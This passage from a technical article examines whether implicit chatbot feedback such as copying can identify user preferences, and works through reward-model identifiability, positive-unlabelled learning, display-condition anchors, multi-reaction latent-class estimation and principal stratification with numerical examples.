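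Swapping the two functions can seriously distort the rewards. In the earlier example, a factual answer and a reply in an open conversation each satisfied 60 per cent of users, but satisfied users copied the factual answer 90 per cent of the time and the conversational reply 5 per cent of the time. With the functions swapped, the reward model scores the factual answer at 90 per cent and the conversational reply at 5 per cent. The naive model would score them at their overall copying rates, 54 and 3 per cent. Both models underrate the conversational reply by a factor of 18 relative to the factual answer, which is the mistake ImplicitRM was designed to avoid.

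*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in medical records. The paper adds that one function can be multiplied by a constant and the other divided by it without changing their product. A constant factor keeps the answers in the right order, but a flexible model can use a different factor for each answer, as in the table above, which can change the order.

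Restricting the shape of the functions removes some of this freedom. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both functions are logistic, so each applies the S-shaped curve σ to a weighted sum of the features. The paper proves that the reaction rates then determine the two functions, but not which one is the preference function. To choose between them, it assumes that the preference function has the larger weights in total, though the data fit the opposite assumption equally well. The theorem does not cover ImplicitRM's networks, because they are much more flexible than logistic functions.

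### Where the training loop stops

In the earlier example with a 30 per cent copying rate, ImplicitRM's training loop brought both estimates to about 55 per cent, although the true values were 60 and 50 per cent. A short calculation shows why.

Consider a single answer and ignore the small constant that Wang and colleagues add for stability. In a full update, the new preference estimate is the average probability that the user was satisfied, taken over copied and uncopied cases:

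s_new = p + (1 − p) × s(1 − t)/(1 − st).

If the current estimates already satisfy st = p, then 1 − p and 1 − st cancel, and

s_new = st + s(1 − t) = s.

The same holds for t, so the update leaves every pair of estimates with the right product unchanged.

If the product is wrong, the update moves both estimates. Subtracting each new estimate from 1 gives

1 − s_new = (1 − s) × (1 − p)/(1 − st)

1 − t_new = (1 − t) × (1 − p)/(1 − st).

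Both right-hand sides contain the same factor, so the ratio (1 − s)/(1 − t) never changes. The starting values fix this ratio, and the ratio and the copying rate together fix the end point. For a copying rate of 20 per cent:

| Starting estimates (s, t) | Ratio (1 − s)/(1 − t) | Final estimates (s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.447, 0.447 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 1/7 | 0.889, 0.225 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 7 | 0.225, 0.889 |

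In the second row, a ratio of 1/7 means that s = (6 + t)/7. Combining this with st = 0.2 gives t² + 6t − 1.4 = 0, whose positive solution is t = 0.225. One round of the loop moves the estimates from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.890, 0.233), which is most of the way to this solution.

So three developers with the same log could conclude that 89, 45 or 22 per cent of users were satisfied, and each of their models would predict the copying rate perfectly.

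ImplicitRM takes many small steps instead of full updates, which changes the path slightly. For this answer, ordinary gradient descent with very small steps goes from (0.9, 0.3) to about (0.895, 0.223). The stabilising constant does not help either, because with full updates it very slowly draws the two estimates together. After enough rounds, both would end near the square root of the copying rate, whatever their true values.

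The problem remains in a real network, even though the network shares its parameters across all answers and so no single starting value decides the result. If the product of the two networks' estimates equals p(x) for every answer, each network's average target equals its current estimate, so training does not shift either estimate on average.

### What the convergence proofs miss

The unbiasedness theorem does not establish which of these end points is correct. It assumes the true group probabilities, but its proof also holds for probabilities calculated from any other pair with the right product. Suppose a developer wrongly believes that 89 per cent of users are satisfied and that 22.5 per cent of those copy. The weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in a world where 89 per cent are satisfied, and it is lowest at 89 per cent. The same argument applies to the estimates of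 the other two developers in the table.

Lin and colleagues tried to close this gap for ReCRec with a lemma that training moves the estimated group probabilities towards the true ones. In their proof, each round of training is meant to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. They claim that this bound reaches its maximum *only* when the estimated probabilities equal the true ones.

As a counterexample, suppose 60 per cent of users like an item and 50 per cent have come across it, but the model swaps these two numbers.

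| Group | True share | Share after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Likes it and has seen it (clicks) | 30% | 30% |
| Likes it but has not seen it | 30% | 20% |
| Dislikes it and has seen it | 20% | 30% |
| Dislikes it and has not seen it | 20% | 20% |

Both columns predict a click rate of 30 per cent. When the model calculates the group probabilities from its own estimates, the quantity in the proof equals the log-likelihood, which depends only on the click rate. Both columns therefore maximize the log-likelihood, although the second is wrong about two of the groups.

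The mistake is in an inequality that Lin and colleagues use to get an upper limit. They replace a varying factor with its smallest possible value, which is valid only if the numbers it multiplies are never positive. These numbers are the logarithms of the ratio of each group's estimated share to its true share. For users who dislike the item and have seen it, the number is log(30/20), which is positive. At least one number is positive whenever the estimates are wrong, because the shares add up to 1, so if the estimate for one group is too low, the estimate for another must be too high.

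The popularity-based version of ReCRec may still produce good estimates, but that depends on whether popularity predicts exposure well, which the lemma does not guarantee.

### The same problem in medicine and search

Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning found this limit before anyone applied the method to chatbots. For example, a patient diagnosed with a disease has it, but a patient without a diagnosis may also have it. The probability of a diagnosis is the probability that a patient has the disease times the probability that doctors detect it in someone who has it. Bekker and Davis call learning with an unknown detection rate "an ill-defined problem", because a patient may lack a diagnosis either because the disease is unlikely or because doctors are unlikely to detect it. Furmańczyk and colleagues write that separating the two probabilities is "clearly impossible in general".

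*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for studies that compare known patients with a second group whose disease status is unknown. It mentions a prostate cancer study in which 20 to 40 per cent of the supposedly healthy group had undetected cancer. Suppose the true share is 40 per cent. The data would fit a share of 10 per cent equally well if a third of the other 90 per cent were healthy people with the same features as the undetected patients. That third is 30 per cent of the group, so 40 per cent of the group would have those features in both cases.

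Search engine logs have the same problem. People click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and they look more at results near the top of the page. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies models that use one network for relevance and another for the chance that the user looks. Estimating the effect of position typically requires the same result to appear in two positions for the same query. Otherwise, a high click rate might be due to either the result's relevance or its position. Chatbot logs seldom allow this comparison because nearly every answer appears only once.

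### Why the models can still score well

An estimate can be accurate even if the log does not guarantee it. The networks' starting values, design and input features favour some of the pairs of functions that fit the log, and the favoured pair may be close to the truth. For example, networks tend to give similar answers similar scores, which makes erratic preferences less likely. This tendency cannot prevent the networks from swapping functions when they have the same design, because both functions are then equally easy for either network to learn.

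Weng and Engelhard tested how well an unrestricted model does in practice. In their main simulation, each of 4,000 patients has four features. Two features determine whether the patient has a condition, and the other two determine how quickly doctors diagnose it. Half of the patients have the condition, and half of those are still undiagnosed when their records end. The unrestricted model learns the probabilities of disease and diagnosis together, using all four features for both. A simpler model predicts diagnoses and treats every undiagnosed patient as healthy.

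The table gives each model's AUC, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.50, and a model trained on the true conditions reaches 0.90 in every setting.

| Simulated setting | Unrestricted model | Model of diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and diagnosis depend on different features | 0.57 | 0.81 |
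| Diagnosis does not depend on any feature | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Patients at high risk get diagnosed sooner | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Patients at high risk get diagnosed later | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| The length of the records also depends on features | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In four of the five settings, the unrestricted model did worse than the model that ignored undiagnosed patients. Weng and Engelhard found that its diagnosis part had often learned who had the condition, as expected after an exchange. They think this part learns faster because it trains directly on the recorded diagnoses. When they specified which features affected diagnosis, the model reached 0.90 in the main simulation. In the last setting, the unrestricted model reached 0.90 without this information, but a researcher with only the diagnoses could not have known that it had succeeded.

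Furmańczyk and colleagues had better results, partly because some of their tests were easier. In one set of simulations, the probability of a label and the probability of being positive both rose with the same weighted sum of features, so even a naive model could put the cases in the right order. Real chat logs may not have this shared pattern. If users enjoy conversations that they rarely copy, preference and readiness move in opposite directions, much as in the fourth row of the table.

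A very rough guess about readiness can also be enough. Furmańczyk and colleagues tested several methods, including one that sets readiness halfway between the reaction rate and 1 and never revises it. For copying rates of 60 and 10 per cent, this gives readiness of 80 and 55 per cent and preference of 75 and 18 per cent. They were surprised by how well it did, and on one medical dataset it did better than all the others. It still assumes that people prefer answers with higher copying rates, so it would fail wherever that is false.

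Wang and colleagues' simulated copies have a similar advantage because the copying rate already ranked the answers correctly. A model can therefore improve on the naive one without separating preference from readiness. Suppose half of the answers satisfy everybody, the rest satisfy nobody, and half of the satisfied users copy. The naive model predicts 50 per cent satisfaction for the good answers and 0 for the bad ones, which gives an R² of 0.50. Now suppose a second model multiplies its estimates of preference and readiness to match the copying rate, and training makes the two equal. Each is then √0.5, or 71 per cent, for the good answers. R² rises to 0.83, although both estimates are wrong. It is unclear whether ImplicitRM's gains arose this way, and a higher R² alone does not rule it out.

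ImplicitRM's features came from an existing reward model, but both networks receive them, so the features do not determine which one will learn preference. Known labels can show which one did, and Wang and colleagues compared learning rates and batch sizes by checking predictions against the original labels. A developer with only a log could train the model several times, get different preference estimates that predict copying equally well, and have no way to choose between them.

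### Preferences and the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows what the person would do in every situation still cannot work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

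Suppose someone keeps copying faulty code. They may want working code and fail to notice the errors, or they may be collecting faulty examples and be very good at finding them. Watching them copy more code would not show which explanation is right if both predict the same choices.

A natural reply is to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

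- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do and always fails.

Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into one of these three explanations. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. They do show that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, with the opposite preferences. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which any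 chosen explanation is short.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the log does not determine preference from copying either. Two explanations are equally simple, each needing only one function and a constant. One is that every satisfied user copies, so that preference equals the copying rate, and the other is that everybody is satisfied with everything.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, calls such explanations "prediction-identical" and notes that either can be used to predict behaviour. The difference therefore doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to forecast how often people will copy, but it does matter once the developer trains a chatbot to raise the estimated preference.

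Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is Wang and colleagues' assumption that nobody copies an answer they dislike, which makes the copying rate a lower limit on satisfaction. To estimate how far satisfaction exceeds that limit, a developer needs either a further assumption about users' readiness to copy or evidence from outside the log.

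## Extra information that makes preference identifiable

A copying rate is a preference probability multiplied by a readiness to react, so anything that fixes one also fixes the other. The extra information can come from the page layout, assumptions about the two functions, direct ratings or other behaviour. Some of it determines the exact share of satisfied users, and some determines only how answers compare.

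### Display conditions that affect only readiness

Suppose a developer shows two answers, A and B, under two page layouts. Layout 1 has a large copy button, and layout 2 hides the button in a menu. Users copy the answers at these rates:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Assume that readiness depends only on the layout and that the layout does not affect preference. With readiness t₁ under layout 1 and t₂ under layout 2,

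s(A) × t₁ = 0.40 and s(B) × t₁ = 0.10

s(A) × t₂ = 0.20 and s(B) × t₂ = 0.05.

Dividing the two equations in either line gives s(A)/s(B) = 4, so A satisfies four times as many users as B. The equations don't determine the shares themselves. Readiness can't exceed 100 per cent, so A satisfies at least 40 per cent of users, but the shares for A and B could be 40 and 10 per cent, 80 and 20, or 100 and 25.

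Either layout alone gives this ratio. A second layout helps when two answers never appear under the same layout. Suppose A appears only under layout 1, where 40 per cent of users copy it, and a third answer, C, appears only under layout 2, where 15 per cent copy it. B appears under both, and its rates imply that layout 2 halves copying. Under layout 1, users would therefore have copied C 30 per cent of the time. The preference ratio between A and C is 4 to 3, although the ratio of their raw rates is nearly 3 to 1.

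In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) work out when such links are sufficient for search engines, where the chance that people look at a result depends on display conditions such as its position. They draw a graph with a point for each display condition and a line between any two conditions under which the same item appeared. They prove that click rates determine relevance up to scale exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that you can follow lines from any point to any other.

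To see why, suppose a wrong model predicts every click rate correctly. For each item x that appeared under condition c, its estimates s′ and t′ satisfy s′(x)t′(c) = s(x)t(c), so

t′(c)/t(c) = s(x)/s′(x).

If an item appeared under two conditions, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the model's estimates of t are wrong by the same factor. In a connected graph, this factor carries over from line to line and applies everywhere, so the relevance estimates have the right ratios. If the graph has two separate parts, each can have its own factor, and the log can't determine how items in one part compare with items in the other.

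In a simulated log with two separate parts, three standard methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with the truth. Collecting more clicks did not solve the problem. Showing one item under a condition from the other part connected the two parts and raised all three correlations to at least 0.98. When new experiments are impractical, Chen and colleagues suggest assuming that users are equally likely to look at an item under two similar conditions, such as neighbouring positions. This gave a correlation of 0.975, but the error can grow with the true difference between the two conditions.

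Even a large log may have a disconnected graph. In TianGong-ST, a real search log, result positions and types combine into 20,704 display conditions, and the graph has 2,900 separate parts. Describing the display in more detail may be more realistic, but it leaves fewer items to link the conditions.

Chatbot logs contain few such links. A developer could create more by storing answers to common questions and showing each one under several layouts, or by treating very similar answers as the same item. The layouts would also have to satisfy an exclusion restriction, since a cramped page might make an answer less satisfying as well as harder to copy.

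The most serious risk is that readiness also depends on the answer. In the earlier example, a factual answer and a conversational reply satisfied equally many users but had copying rates of 54 and 3 per cent. If a second layout halves both rates, to 27 and 1.5 per cent, the four rates fit the method's equations perfectly, and the developer wrongly concludes that users prefer the factual answer by 18 to 1.

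### Features that affect only preference

Bekker and Davis let readiness vary with the case but assume that it depends only on certain known features, which they call propensity attributes. Preference may depend on all the features. They think this assumption is often reasonable because the people who label cases may not see every feature or may find some hard to interpret.

Suppose task type is the only propensity attribute for copying. Readiness to copy then has one value for all factual questions and another for all conversations. Within each type, an answer with twice another's copying rate satisfies twice as many users. The developer can therefore use copying rates to rank conversational replies against each other, but still can't compare them with factual answers.

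Bekker and Davis fix the scale by adding an assumption they call local certainty. For copying, it requires each type of task to include some recognisable kind of case in which every user is satisfied. In their example of classifying web pages, any page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial, whatever led someone to label it. The highest copying rate within each type then equals users' readiness to copy for that type. If the highest rates are 90 per cent for factual answers and 5 per cent for conversation, copying rates of 54 and 3 per cent both imply that 60 per cent of users were satisfied.

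If even the best conversational replies satisfy only 80 per cent of users, the highest copying rate for conversation is 4 per cent. A reply with a rate of 3 per cent appears to satisfy 75 per cent of users when it actually satisfies 60 per cent. Conversational replies are still ranked correctly against each other, but conversation as a whole looks better than it should.

The list of attributes also has to be complete. If people are less willing to copy long answers, but the developer has listed only the type of task, the model will underestimate satisfaction with long answers. A correct list can help a great deal, as it did with Weng and Engelhard's simulated medical records.

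### Assumed shapes for preference and readiness

A developer who can't say which features affect readiness could instead assume a formula for both functions, such as the logistic one in the theorem of Furmańczyk and colleagues. The reaction rates can then determine the two functions, but not which one is preference and which is readiness. For example, if there is one feature x, preference could be σ(3x) and readiness σ(x). When x is very low, the copying rate is close to e^(4x), which gives the sum of the two weights, 4. When x is very high, the rate falls short of 100 per cent by about e^(−x), which gives the smaller weight, 1. The weights must therefore be 3 and 1, but either could belong to preference.

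This method recovers exact values, including the scale, but it depends on the curve's precise shape. Few answers in a real log will have copying rates near 100 per cent, so the upper end of the curve may be missing. If the true functions are not quite logistic, the estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data.

Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, tell the two functions apart by assuming, like Furmańczyk and colleagues, that preference has the larger weights. In their theoretical analysis, they fit both functions, add up the absolute weights in each, and take the one with the larger total as preference. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, justify a similar rule by arguing that an expert's chance of labelling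 a case should change smoothly with its features. For example, an ecologist who records a species at one place will probably also record it nearby.

The result also depends on how one measures size. Shajarisales and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squared weights. Suppose one function has weights 3 and 0 and the other has weights 2 and 2. By their measure, the sizes are 3 and 2.83, so the first function would be labeled preference. If one added up the absolute weights instead, the sizes would be 3 and 4, and the second function would get that label. Changing the units of a feature, such as measuring length in sentences instead of words, can also change the result.

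For copying, the rule could easily assign the labels backwards. In the example with factual questions and conversation, preference was the same for both, while readiness fell from 90 to 5 per cent. If task type matters most in the log, readiness will have the larger weights, and the rule will label it preference.

Shajarisales and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need this rule. They borrow a formula from experiments on perception, in which people sometimes guess correctly and sometimes miss an obvious signal:

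readiness = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × σ(weighted sum of features).

Here γ is the minimum level of readiness and λ is the rate of lapses, so the maximum is 1 − λ. Preference keeps the ordinary logistic form, which can approach 0, so the two functions no longer have the same form. Shajarisales and colleagues prove that the reaction rates determine both functions if there are at least two features, γ is above zero and a few other conditions hold.

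They tested both versions on data from an experiment in which volunteers judged whether pictures contained animals. They used only the correct reports of animals as labels and tried to identify the other animal pictures. For one volunteer, the naive method classified 89.5 per cent of pictures correctly, the version with guesses and lapses 90.5 per cent, and a model trained on the true classes 96.0 per cent. Results for the four other volunteers were similar, so the gain over the naive method was real but small.

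### Ratings and reactions with a known meaning

Asking users whether they are satisfied settles the scale directly. In the table with two layouts, suppose 400 randomly chosen users must rate answer A before they continue, and 80 per cent say they are satisfied. The ratio of 4 to 1 then implies that B satisfies 20 per cent, and that readiness is 50 per cent under layout 1 and 25 per cent under layout 2. The ratings of A are an anchor, an observation whose relation to preference is known. Sampling error is about four percentage points for A and one for B.

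Anchors help less when readiness can vary from answer to answer. Bekker and Davis mention that labelling a small random sample can reveal the overall share of positive cases. Suppose half the users see an answer with a copying rate of 60 per cent, half see one with a rate of 10 per cent, and such a sample shows that 80 per cent of all users are satisfied. Each answer could satisfy 80 per cent of its users, or the first could satisfy 100 per cent and the second 60 per cent, or the reverse, so the developer still doesn't know which one people prefer.

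The ratings therefore have to cover each kind of answer. Suppose 500 users rate factual answers and 500 rate conversational replies, and 300 in each group are satisfied. If 270 of the satisfied users copied the factual answer and 15 copied the conversational one, readiness is 90 per cent for factual answers and 5 per cent for conversational replies. The developer can use these figures for unrated answers of the same kinds if readiness is similar within each kind. A conversational reply with a copying rate of 4 per cent would then have a preference probability of 4/5, or 80 per cent.

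This last estimate is very uncertain because only 15 of the 300 satisfied users copied a reply. Readiness for conversation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 per cent, so the reply could satisfy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent of users. Narrowing the range for readiness to a tenth of its width would take about a hundred times as many ratings. Anchors are least precise where reactions are rare, which is also where the naive model does worst.

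The ratings must be compulsory, or nearly so, because users who volunteer ratings may be more satisfied than those who don't, as in the earlier example of invitations to rate. But users who have to rate may tap any rating just to continue.

A rare reaction can also serve as an anchor if its meaning is clear. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) uses Twitter's "See less often" button this way. People seldom click it, but a click is strong evidence that they did not value a post. The paper combines these clicks with more common behaviour, such as likes and retweets, in a model whose hidden variable is whether the user values the post.

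A chatbot could have a similar button. Suppose that only dissatisfied users click it and that those who click are typical of all dissatisfied users. If 4 per cent of the people who click also copied the answer, then about 4 per cent of all dissatisfied users copy. The developer doesn't have to assume that dissatisfied users never copy. Suppose further that 28 per cent of all users copy and that a survey puts the share of satisfied users at 60 per cent. The readiness of satisfied users is then

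(0.28 − 0.40 × 0.04)/0.60 = 0.44.

Without the survey, the button data are consistent with any share of satisfied users from 25 to 100 per cent. The people who click may also be atypical. If they are the angriest users, they probably copy less than other dissatisfied users, so the developer will underestimate how many copies come from dissatisfied people.

### Choices between a stronger and a weaker model

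Sometimes a developer knows which of two models gives better answers on average, although not which answer is better in a particular case. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use this knowledge to estimate how carefully each user chooses. A user sees one answer from model A and one from model B and clicks on the one they prefer. Cai and Li call the user's reliability η. A user with η = 1 chooses as people in general would, and a user with η = 0 chooses at random. If people in general prefer model A's answer with probability μ, this user chooses it with probability

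1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Suppose μ is 74 per cent and a user chooses model A in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62 per cent. That rate is 12 percentage points above chance, compared with 24 points for a fully reliable user, so η is 12/24, or 0.5.

Choices alone are not enough to separate users' reliability from the difference between the models. Cai and Li point out that users choose model A 60 per cent of the time if everybody is fully reliable and μ is 60 per cent, but also if everybody has a reliability of 0.2 and μ is 100 per cent. This resembles the trade-off between preference and readiness, and the solution is again an anchor. They suggest that experts could estimate μ by judging "a few tens" of comparisons.

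Fifty expert judgements may be too few. If they give a result of 74 per cent, the true μ could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 86 per cent, and the reliability of the user in the example would then be anywhere from 1 to 0.33. The user's own 50 choices add further sampling error. Cai and Li reduce this second error by estimating how reliability is distributed across all users, so they don't have to judge each person from 50 choices alone.

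They tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. With probability η, a simulated user chose the answer that an existing reward model scored higher, and otherwise the user chose at random. Cai and Li estimated reliability, discarded the least reliable fifth of users and trained a chatbot on the remaining choices. They then measured how often the trained chatbot beat its untrained version:

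| Difference between the two models | All users | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| μ = 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| μ = 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last column shows the result of selecting users by their true reliability, which a developer could not observe. When the models were equally good, the method brought no improvement because it relies on a difference in quality between them. When they differed, filtering helped even though it reduced the amount of data. But the simulated users followed the assumed formula, so these results don't show whether real users do.

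The method estimates reliability, not preference, and it defines a reliable user as one who agrees with people in general. Suppose someone carefully chooses the shorter answer every time, and the weaker model writes the shorter answer in half the comparisons. That person will choose each model half the time and look like someone who clicks at random. Discarding users rated unreliable may therefore discard people with unusual tastes.

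Cai and Li also assume that everyone asks similar questions and that reliability is the same for every question. They suggest grouping questions by topic, since model A may be much better at code but no better at writing. They also expect users to pay less attention to long answers, which would require estimating reliability separately for each kind of comparison.

### Several reactions to the same answer

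A user who likes an answer may copy it, read to the end and share it. If these three reactions are independent given satisfaction, an analyst can infer the share of satisfied users from how often each combination of reactions occurs, without any ratings. Independent here means that among satisfied users, those who copy are no more likely than the others to share or read to the end, and likewise among dissatisfied users.

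Suppose each reaction has one rate among satisfied users and another among dissatisfied users. With two reactions, there are five unknowns (the share of satisfied users and four rates) but only three independent frequencies in the log, which is too few. With three reactions, there are seven unknowns and eight possible combinations of reactions, which give seven independent frequencies. Statisticians have long known that three such measurements can generally identify two hidden classes, but not which class is the satisfied one.

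The calculation works through covariances, which measure how often two reactions occur together beyond what their separate rates would predict. Write π for the share of satisfied users and d₁ for the difference between the rates of the first reaction among satisfied and dissatisfied users, and likewise d₂ and d₃. Under independence, the covariance of the first two reactions is

C₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂,

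and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The average product of all three reactions' deviations from their means is

M = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

Squaring M and dividing by the three covariances cancels the differences:

M²/(C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π)²/(π(1 − π)).

The developer can compute the left-hand side from the log and solve for π. Suppose the covariances are 0.048 for copying and reading to the end, 0.024 for copying and sharing, and 0.030 for reading and sharing, and that M is −0.0024. The left-hand side is then 1/6, which gives π(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is either 60 or 40 per cent. If satisfied users copy more than dissatisfied users, π is 60 per cent, because M is negative.

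The developer can then calculate the rates for each group. If 34 per cent of all users copy, 60 per cent read to the end and 20 per cent share, the results are:

| Reaction | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 50% | 10% |
| Reads to the end | 80% | 30% |
| Shares | 30% | 5% |

These rates can be used to calculate the probability that an individual user is satisfied. It is 99 per cent for a user who does all three things, 61 per cent for one who only copies, and 15 per cent for one who does none of them. A developer could train a reward model on these probabilities. This approach recovers exact values and, unlike ImplicitRM, allows for dissatisfied users who copy.

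But the calculation finds whatever hidden division makes the three reactions independent, and this may not be satisfaction. Suppose the two columns of the table instead describe the 60 per cent of users who have plenty of time and the 40 per cent who are in a hurry. The log would look exactly the same, and the developer would train the chatbot on how much time its users have instead of how satisfied they are.

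Independence can also fail because two reactions record nearly the same event. For short answers in the mouse and gaze study by Chang and colleagues, mouse position was only weakly related to where people looked. For medium and long answers, the two were strongly correlated because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. If we assumed independence, we would mistake much of this correlation for agreement about quality.

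Chang and colleagues did not need that assumption, because their participants had to state a preference before they could ask the next question. Their model learned from these required choices how mouse and gaze records relate to preference. Participants tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The model was 64 per cent accurate with both records, 63 per cent without the gaze records and 61 per cent without the mouse records, so the two contain much of the same information.

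They also used the predictions to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models on a scale from 1 to 10. Training with a reward model that read only text raised the average score by 0.12 points, training with predictions based on mouse and gaze records raised it by 0.19, and training with predictions that left out gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding the gaze records improved the predictions slightly but made the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Once the prediction model has learned from such a sample, it can interpret mouse movements without further ratings, provided other users behave like the participants.

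### Later outcomes and rich information about users

A developer may also know what happens after the reaction, such as whether the user returns the next day. In their work on advertising, Luo and colleagues use buyers' spending in this way. But they first need the shares of the four groups, which a later outcome does not supply in their method. They obtain the shares by assuming a value for the odds ratio

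(always-reactors × never-reactors)/(quality-tracking × contrarian reactors),

written here with the terms for chatbot users. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who would react to one answer are also more likely to react to the other. In the example where users copied 30 per cent of better answers and 12 per cent of worse ones, different values give:

| Odds ratio | Always | Tracking | Contrarian | Never | Copies of the better answer from tracking |
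|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 26.4% | 8.4% | 61.6% | 88% |
| 6 | 8% | 22% | 4% | 66% | 73% |
| Infinite | 12% | 18% | 0% | 70% | 60% |

The first row is the case of independent reactions and the last is monotonicity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't identify the odds ratio and recommend trying a range of values, which they did with 20,000 records from Criteo, an advertising company. As they raised the assumed ratio from 1 to about 55, the estimated share of always buyers went from 5 to over 60 per cent.

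Once the shares are fixed, the later outcome can show how the groups differ. Suppose always-reactors make up 20 per cent of those who copy a better answer about spreadsheets and 60 per cent of those who copy one about travel. If 58 per cent of the first set of users return the next day and 74 per cent of the second, the return rates A for always-reactors and Q for quality-tracking reactors satisfy

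0.2A + 0.8Q = 0.58

0.6A + 0.4Q = 0.74.

The solution is A = 90 per cent and Q = 50 per cent. This works only if each group returns equally often in both kinds of task. Luo and colleagues use a weaker assumption, which lets a feature shift a group's average outcome as long as its effect adds to those of the other features.

The method then assigns people to groups to maximize revenue, which can mean not choosing a person's most probable group. In simulations it put only 39 to 43 per cent of people in the correct group, about the same as always choosing the most probable one. It earned slightly more because it avoided the costlier mistakes. That is useful for an advertiser, but a developer could not reliably use it to identify which copies depended on quality.

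All these calculations assume that the recorded features account for who sees which answer. *Identification and estimation of causal effects* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how two indirect clues can compensate for an unrecorded cause. Suppose the log doesn't record whether users are at work, which affects both the answers they get and how often they copy. One clue could be the type of network they use, if it has no effect of its own on copying. The other could be whether they copied an earlier, unrelated answer, which the current answer cannot have influenced. If both clues reflect the unrecorded cause closely enough and monotonicity holds, the data identify the group shares. Either clue could fail, for example if an office network blocks copying.

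With detailed information about users, a developer can estimate how much the better answer benefits quality-tracking reactors. Zhang, Doss and Huling (2026), in *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability*, rely on the assumption in their title. Applied to copying, principal ignorability has two parts for users with the same recorded features:

- After the better answer, always-reactors and quality-tracking reactors have the same average outcome.
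- After the worse answer, never-reactors and quality-tracking reactors have the same average outcome.

Under this assumption and monotonicity, the average effect for quality-tracking reactors with given features is

(average outcome of those who copied the better answer) − (average outcome of those who did not copy the worse answer).

Zhang and colleagues apply this approach to a trial of a care programme for patients with frequent hospital stays. The patients knew whether they had been offered the programme, so the offer could have affected even those who did not take part, which made an exclusion restriction implausible. Principal ignorability allows for such effects. They can also occur with chatbots, since a user who never copies an answer may still read a good one, find it useful and return the next day.

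Principal ignorability lets a developer estimate a later benefit only if the recorded features capture the relevant differences between the groups, and it cannot identify anybody's preference from a copy. In the invented example at the start, 90 per cent of habitual copiers returned after a good answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who copied only good answers. If the developer knew nothing else about these users, principal ignorability would assign both groups the combined rate of 60 per cent. Recording how often each person copied in the past would help to separate the groups.

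## Which assumptions data can refute

Every method of inferring preference from reactions depends on assumptions about users. Data can contradict some of these assumptions, but others are consistent with anything a developer could observe.

| Assumption | Data | Pattern that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| A better answer never stops anyone from copying | Randomised answers | Some group of users copies the worse answer more often |
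| An invitation never stops anyone from rating and never changes a rating | Randomised invitations | Positive or negative ratings become rarer with the invitation |
| A layout changes readiness by the same factor for every answer | The same answers under two layouts | The layout changes their copying rates by different factors |
| Preference and readiness are independent | One ordinary log | None |
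| Reactions to the two answers are independent | Randomised answers | None |

### Reversals within subgroups

When a developer randomises the answers, a lower copying rate for the better answer refutes monotonicity, whether overall or within any group of users or questions.

Suppose a tenth of the questions in the copying example ask for jokes, and users copy 4 per cent of the better jokes and 9 per cent of the worse ones, perhaps to make fun of them. On all other questions, the rates are about 33 and 12 per cent. The overall rates are still 30 and 12 per cent, which is consistent with monotonicity. But the reversal for jokes refutes it, because at least 5 per cent of the people who ask for jokes must be contrarian reactors.

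If 1,000 people saw each kind of joke, chance would hardly ever produce such a reversal. But a developer who checks a hundred groups will probably find a few smaller reversals by chance, and has to correct for the number of checks. The groups must also be defined only by facts from before the user saw the answer, such as the topic. The group "users who read to the end" is unsuitable because the answer affects who is in it.

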